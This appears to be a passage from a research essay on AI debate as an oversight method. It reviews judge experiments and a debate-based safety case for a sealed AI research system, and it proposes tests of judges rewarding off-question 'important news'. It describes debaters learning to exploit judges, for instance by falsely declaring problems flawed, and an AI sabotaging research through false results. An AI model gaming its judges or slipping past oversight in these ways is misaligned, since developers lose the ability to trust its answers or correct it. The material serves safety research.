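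The extra guidance didn't help. Participants who received it ended up right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 itself was right 75% of the time, so people could have done as well by accepting all its answers. In both groups, doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Many said they had found nothing to contradict it. The guidance may have been part of the problem, since experts thought only 39% of the questions it suggested for the items GPT-4 got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

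Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. They couldn't measure how large this bias was, because every participant saw GPT-4's answer before doing any research. Some trust in GPT-4 was also reasonable, given its record. Participants moved less towards its answer when it was wrong, but they still moved towards it, so a developer who trained on their increasingly confident verdicts would have rewarded many of its mistakes.

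In the same paper, Recchia and colleagues reanalysed conversations from a 2022 experiment in which people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged fewer messages with the model were more often right. This suggests that people with the model did better because many gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

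This strategy can look like good oversight. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of two-option questions, and the model is right 75% of the time on every kind of question. If the person guesses the rest, they score 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 70%. If they accept the model's answers to the rest, they score 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.75 = 85%. The team does better than either would alone, although the person never caught a mistake by examining the model's argument. As the questions get harder and the share the person knows approaches zero, the team's advantage over the model disappears.

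### From assigned sides to open answers

The earlier experiments mainly tested whether a debate helps a judge choose between two given answers. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) summarises them. In 2022, short debates between people about stories the judge hadn't read did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that longer debates helped when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues got good results with AI debaters on the same kind of question. Much of the benefit in these tests may have come from the debaters' quotations, which gave judges evidence they couldn't otherwise see.

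Kenton, Siegel and colleagues therefore added mathematics, coding, logic and image questions on which the judge had the same information as the debaters. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. But the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so consultancy was easy to beat. Debate gave little or no benefit over judges answering the question themselves, unless the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't.

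When the AI chose its own side and had no opponent, it persuaded the judge about equally often whether its answer was right or wrong. Adding an opponent made the judge much better at noticing a wrong choice and slightly worse at accepting a right one.

Unlike these comparisons, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained models to debate, again about stories the judge could not see. The judge became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. Julian Michael explained in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that an earlier AI judge had believed a lone consultant about 90% of the time, which made consultancy look worse than it had to. The team therefore trained a judge whose confidence matched its accuracy. Debate was still the only method in which greater skill at arguing significantly improved the judge's verdicts.

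In the experiments of 2026, debaters began writing their own solutions instead of defending one of two assigned answers, and the judge could usually see everything they saw. Researchers who trained debaters also switched to measuring whether the proposer's own answers became more accurate, because users would receive those answers. By this measure, debate can succeed even if the judge gets worse, as it did for Wells and colleagues.

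### What a correctness prompt leaves out

These judges were swayed by length, confidence and the mere fact that somebody had made a claim. They never had to choose between a correct answer and an important one. Kenton and colleagues told the judge to decide "solely" on whether Alice's original solution was correct, and to ignore persuasive language. Under that rule, a warning about a failing dam counts as a wrong answer to a mathematics problem. Irving and colleagues' original instruction, to reward the most true and useful information, would have let the judge consider such a warning.

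Even with this prompt, the judge didn't always decide on correctness. Alice's trick of declaring a problem flawed sometimes worked, although her instructions stated that every problem could be solved. Bob sometimes complained about the wording, such as by asking whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. This occasionally won him a few of the judge's eight votes, but rarely a majority. In another test, the judge was asked to compare two solutions and pick the better one. Alice learned to exploit the judge even faster in this test, because it chose on grounds other than correctness. The researchers didn't investigate what those grounds were.

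Such cases show that a judge's behaviour can depart from its instructions, as Collman argues, but not that it does so for the reason he gives. The judge he describes knows which answer is correct but deliberately rewards something else because it matters more. Kenton and colleagues' judge either made mistakes about correctness or favoured features that no one would call important. A better judge would make fewer such mistakes, but might be more easily persuaded to reward a true claim about something more important than the question.

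### A test of the question-ignoring argument

An experiment with modest stakes could separate these explanations. Two debaters receive an easy question, such as which of two towns is further north. Alice answers correctly. Bob ignores the question and gives the judge a code that releases a donation to a charity she chose beforehand. The judge can use the code whichever debater she rewards, so she doesn't need to rule for Bob to help the charity today.

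The donation is worth $1, $10 or $100. Bob's message has the same length and tone in each case, because the judge might otherwise respond to those. Each judge rules on four debates at each value. These are mixed with ordinary debates between a right and a wrong answer, to check whether she is paying attention. At the end, the experimenters pick one debate at random and carry out its consequences.

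The experimenters also vary what judges know about training.

| Group | What happens after the verdict | What the judge hears about it |
|---|---|---|
| No training | Nothing | The verdict affects nobody else |
| Training explained | A later participant meets a debater who behaves like the winner | The experimenters explain this before the debates |
| Training argued | The same | Bob also argues that he should win for this reason, and Alice replies |

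In the last two groups, rewarding Bob gets a later participant a code of the same value, while rewarding Alice gets that person only an answer about towns. Half of each group must pick the better answer to the question, and the other half must reward the most true, useful information, making six groups in all.

The main result is the share of verdicts that favor Bob. If this share rises with the size of the donation only when the verdict affects a later participant, judges are treating their verdicts as a training signal, as Collman expects. If it rises just as much in the group without training, judges are rewarding importance for some other reason, perhaps gratitude. If it rises only after Bob has made his case, developers should worry more about skilled debaters than about judges' own inclinations.

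The donations also show how much, in dollars, a judge values following the rules. The codes always work, so the judge's credence p is close to 1, and a consequentialist judge rules for Bob when b > a + c. If she rules for Alice at $10 and for Bob at $100, then the direct answer and the link between questions and answers are together worth between $10 and $100 to her. The experimenters could also vary p by announcing that only half of the codes work.

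The experimenters would need about 263 independent verdicts per group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20% in verdicts for Bob, at the usual 5% significance level. But verdicts from the same judge are correlated. If that correlation is 0.3 and each judge sees four $100 debates, each group needs 263 × (1 + 3 × 0.3), or about 500 verdicts, from 125 judges. The total is 750 people, about seven times as many as Recchia and colleagues recruited. The experimenters should publish their hypotheses and analysis before collecting any data, as Recchia and colleagues did.

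This would test judges, but Collman's prediction also covers what debaters learn. A companion experiment could train two debaters as Wells and colleagues did and give both a private list of true facts, from trivial to urgent, which they may mention or ignore. In one version of the judge's prompt, the experimenters would ask only about correctness. In another, they would ask for the most true, useful information, and in a third they would add that the verdict affects what the debaters say in future. At each stage of training, they would count the off-question verdicts and measure the share of each answer that addresses the question. Collman expects debaters to add information before they drop the answer, so the share should fall gradually. Wells and colleagues paid about $250 for a run of 100 steps, so running each prompt three times might cost around $2,250.

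If human judges still decided by the question they were asked when $100 was at stake, Collman could reply that an optimal debater would offer far more and argue better. No affordable experiment can rule this out. But if the share of verdicts for Bob were the same at $1, $10 and $100, Collman would have to explain why it should start to rise at higher stakes. If the share rose steadily with the stakes, developers would have reason to expect trouble well before debaters reach optimal play.

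## What do current safety arguments assume about the judge?

The experiments so far don't show how often a judge would reward important news over a direct answer. Anyone who relies on debate to make an AI system safe needs an upper limit on that frequency. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) shows where the limit would fit in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The four researchers, all at the UK AI Security Institute, don't think anyone can make their case convincing with current techniques. They wrote the sketch to find out which parts are missing.

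### A researcher in a sealed datacentre

The system in the sketch does AI research for the company that built it. One copy advises the developers and can't run code. Another copy works in a datacentre with no outside connection. It receives a question, works for perhaps 12 hours on what would take people a week or two, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. Buhl and colleagues focus on the risk that the system sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results. Their case depends on four claims.

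1. Training has brought the debaters close to optimal play.
2. Debaters who play that well give wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. That share stays below a limit, ε, while the system is in use, because the developers keep holding debates about its answers and retraining it on the verdicts.
4. A system with that error rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The fourth claim restricts the argument to low-stakes settings, where a few bad decisions can do only limited damage before the next round of retraining. The developers estimate Z, the number of bad actions it would take to sabotage the research, and calculate how likely the system is to take that many before it is retrained. Nobody can tell in advance which errors the judge will miss, so the calculation treats every error as if it did the worst possible harm.

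Buhl and colleagues also limit the system to technical questions and exclude any that involve value judgements, since they expect people to have fewer systematic biases about AI research. This exclusion is hard to maintain because one of the advising copy's tasks is to help prioritise research directions, and that requires a view of which results matter.

### What good human input means

The second claim requires what Buhl and colleagues call good human input, meaning that human judges, or models that simulate them, reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions they will actually receive. The researchers expect random errors to average out during training, so they worry about systematic ones. They want evidence that people's systematic errors are small, and separate evidence that the simulated judge closely matches the people. To test the people, they suggest trial debates. Developers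 could compare the verdicts with known answers in mathematics and look for known biases in other subjects. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case.

The sketch defines honesty as giving correct answers, so a judge who knows the correct answer but deliberately rewards something more important counts as making a systematic error. An accurate simulation of her would make the same error. Only the trial debates could reveal it, and only if the debaters in them had already learned to offer urgent news.

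The habit of rewarding important news would also affect the standard used to assess debate in the sketch. Buhl and colleagues imagine a procedure, M, that explores every possible argument and reply and consults a simulated judge at the end of each path. M would take far too much computation to run, but they suppose that its answers would mostly be true, and they want debate to reach the same answers with much less computation. As with HCH, if the judges in M reward important news, any debate that reproduces M's answers would inherit the habit. Irving, one of the four researchers, wrote in an online comment that systematic human bias can make the full computation unsafe, whether or not training reproduces it. He called this "a big issue" and mentioned that people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes, which is a bias about the subject the system would research.

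If the other claims held, they would then make matters worse. Debaters closer to optimal play would be better at finding news that wins debates, and retraining during use would keep rewarding them for finding it.

The sketch includes one check on relevance. Before the developers use a paper, a specially trained version of the model debates whether the paper contains untrue claims and whether it is informative "relative to the original question". The paper has to pass several of these debates. If an off-question paper had an independent 50% chance of passing each debate, it would have a 12.5% chance of passing three. But if an appeal that persuaded the judge once persuaded her every time, the chance of passing all three would still be 50%.

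### A limit of 1% and a habit of 3%

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the safety case permits errors on 1% of questions. The judges never mistake a false answer for a true one, but on 3% of questions they reward answers that don't address the question, and the system learns to give such answers there. Most of these questions come from the company's leaders, who can do more than its engineers with urgent news.

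| Who asks | Questions | Off-question answers rewarded | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 9,500 | 50 | 0.5% |
| Leaders | 500 | 250 | 50% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 300 | 3% |

Suppose a developer tests the judges on engineers' questions, perhaps because those have known answers, finds an error rate of 0.5%, and concludes that they are well within the limit. The true rate is three times the limit, and half of the leaders' questions go unanswered. This pattern isn't inevitable, because a direct answer is also usually worth more when a leader asks the question, which gives the judge a reason to keep to it.

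To see how this affects the fourth claim, suppose the system takes 1,000 actions before each reset and needs 25 bad ones to sabotage the research. If errors are independent and occur 1% of the time, the chance of 25 or more is below 1 in 10,000. At 3%, it is about 85%. The actual chance of sabotage may be lower, because many of the off-question answers may be harmless or even useful. But the calculation has to count them all as the worst possible errors, so it no longer shows that the system is safe. The developer could repair the argument by showing that sabotage takes at least 60 bad actions, because the chance of that many is below 1 in 100,000 even at a 3% error rate.

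Errors can't be repaired this way when a single one could be disastrous. Buhl and colleagues hope to extend their argument to high-stakes settings, and they find it plausible that people make fewer errors where errors are more severe, so that the remaining ones are inconsequential. That is a reasonable guess about honest mistakes, because people take more care when the stakes are higher. But if the question-ignoring argument is right, off-question verdicts should be more common in these cases, since a judge has the strongest motive to depart from the question when the news is most valuable. Researchers would therefore have to measure the two kinds of error separately.

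### Choosing the error rate

An error rate also depends on which questions the developer counts. In its post on systematic human error, UK AISI states the assumption that people are wrong on at most a share ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ. That distribution could cover the questions people normally face, or the ones trained debaters create by choosing what to dispute. People might be wrong on only 1% of ordinary questions while the debaters steer most disputes into that 1%. The developer can observe which questions the trained debaters produce, but still has to assume that people answer them well.

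The post proposes a protocol that tolerates some errors. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to show that it is false. Bob may overwrite the judge's answers on up to a share ε of questions, so under optimal play Alice wins only if her argument would survive that many errors. This could stop Alice from winning through a judge's preference for important news if ε is large enough. If ε is 1% and judges depart from the question on 3% of questions, Bob can overwrite at most a third of those verdicts.

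Wei Dai, a commenter, asked how anyone could set ε for questions without known answers. Irving suggested comparing ordinary judges with larger, more expert teams who take more time. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it a little, which he admitted "isn't amazing". The comparison with experts would reveal errors caused by carelessness or ignorance, but Collman's judge is neither careless nor ignorant. Experts who studied Bob's news for a week might agree that he should win, in which case the comparison would show no error. The developer would have to ask the experts only whether the winner answered the question.

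*Can we trust the judge*, a proposal that builds on the 2025 sketch, would model human judges with signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell two kinds of case apart from how readily they say "yes". This could help here because Collman's judge would score very well on the first measure. The developer would need to measure how readily she rewards each kind of answer while varying the importance of the news.

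AI research may be a less suitable subject than the sketch supposes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that alignment research is full of tasks that are hard to supervise, and that automating it will lead to more undetected systematic errors than human researchers make. Debate may not help, because it has no good way to combine pieces of evidence that depend on one another. For example, ten experiments may all support a safety method because they share one flawed test. A judge who assesses each experiment alone could approve all ten without noticing that together they provide little more evidence than one would. Deciding how much the ten results matter is part of the technical question, so a judge who avoids ethical questions still has to judge importance.

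*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises how AI researchers have adapted the safety case from safety-critical industries. Engineers in those industries use it throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas much alignment work uses it to justify a finished system at deployment. The criticism applies only partly to Buhl and colleagues, whose argument covers training and continues through use. But looking for hazards throughout a system's life is good advice for judges, because developers settle the instructions, the length limits and what each judge sees before training starts, and all of these affect off-question verdicts.

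### Does the judge want the truth?

Google DeepMind's 2025 approach to AI safety also has AI systems point out flaws in each other's work to a judge. In an online discussion of it, a critic objected that the method assumes alignment in many places, for example by assuming that developers can give the judge or the debaters the goal of reaching the truth. A defender replied that the debaters don't need this goal, because the rules are supposed to make honesty the winning strategy. The defender granted that the judge does need it, but didn't see why that was "a terrible assumption."

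The critic accepted this for human judges but called it "a wild assumption" for AI judges. DeepMind had suggested using the previous generation of AI, once aligned, to judge the next. The critic doubted that any existing model was fully aligned and expected each generation to be no better aligned than the one before. The defender thought alignment could improve or worsen between generations, because a more capable model may also be better at finding situations in which a model would misbehave, and developers could then train its successor on those situations.

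The two agreed about human judges. But Collman's judge wants the truth and still rewards Bob. For debate to produce direct answers, she must also want her verdict to show which debater answered the question.

That stronger assumption is still reasonable in many settings. Developers can select and coach the judges, and the kind of debate Buhl and colleagues describe uses local judging, which gives debaters little opportunity to plead with the judge about the state of the world.

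Low stakes may also weaken the motive. In the earlier example, Bob could win only if b, the value of encouraging his news, was above 21. If the sealed datacentre and the narrow subject reduce b from 1,000 to 15, Alice wins.

In the safety case, "low-stakes" limits the harm that a few errors can do, but not the good that an answer can do. Buhl and colleagues say that some low-stakes uses may be highly consequential, such as alignment research that prevents a later catastrophe. Suppose someone asks how a program should store its intermediate results, and Bob reports a dangerous flaw in the company's next model. A judge who knows what the research is for may value that report enormously and care very little about storage. In that case b stays high, and the direct answer is worth almost nothing to her. The developers monitor questions to keep them on permitted subjects, but a permitted question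 can still receive an answer about something else.

### Asking a truthful system what to do

In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael rejects the argument that truthfulness would be enough to solve alignment. According to that argument, anyone could ask a system that always told the truth what the right thing to do was, and then do it. Michael thinks its supporters defend a modest claim, that oversight can reach any conclusion a sufficiently dedicated and thoughtful person would reach, and then treat that claim as if it covered questions about values. He doesn't believe that developers have a training signal for those questions.

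Michael describes two gaps. People often fail to say what they want, which he calls the specification gap. What they think they want may also differ from what they would want after better reflection, which he calls the idealization gap. Debate can't easily close either, because the debaters need to understand a person's values to know which arguments are relevant, and people's values differ. He proposes experiments in which an AI system helps someone with a naive idea of what they want to reflect and write a better specification. An experiment would succeed if the person looked back and preferred the new version. He concedes that a system could manipulate someone into preferring it, so researchers would have to work out when to trust that preference.

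A truthful system may not be enough, even for someone who knows exactly what they want. Suppose the village council asks which pump to buy, and the system truthfully names the cheapest reliable one but doesn't mention that vaccines are spoiling in the clinic's broken refrigerator. To protect the council, the system has to volunteer information that nobody knew to ask for. Similarly, a research paper can be correct in every sentence but omit that its method fails on larger models. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that their checks might miss misleading framings, and list the step from honest answers to aligned actions as an open problem.

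The system must also answer the question it was asked. If the council asks whether the recommended pump could contaminate the water, and the system replies with news about the refrigerator, the council can't check the recommendation. A developer who asks "Did you alter the test results?" needs a yes or no, however valuable the other information the system could offer. Follow-up questions are the main way to expose a harmful plan, and they work only if the system can't avoid answering by changing the subject.

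Asking "What should we do?" would make the refrigerator part of a direct answer, but almost any other useful advice would answer that question too. A judge could no longer catch a debater by noticing that it has changed the subject. She would have to rank the pump, the refrigerator and everything else the council might do, which requires the kind of value judgement that the 2025 safety case excludes.
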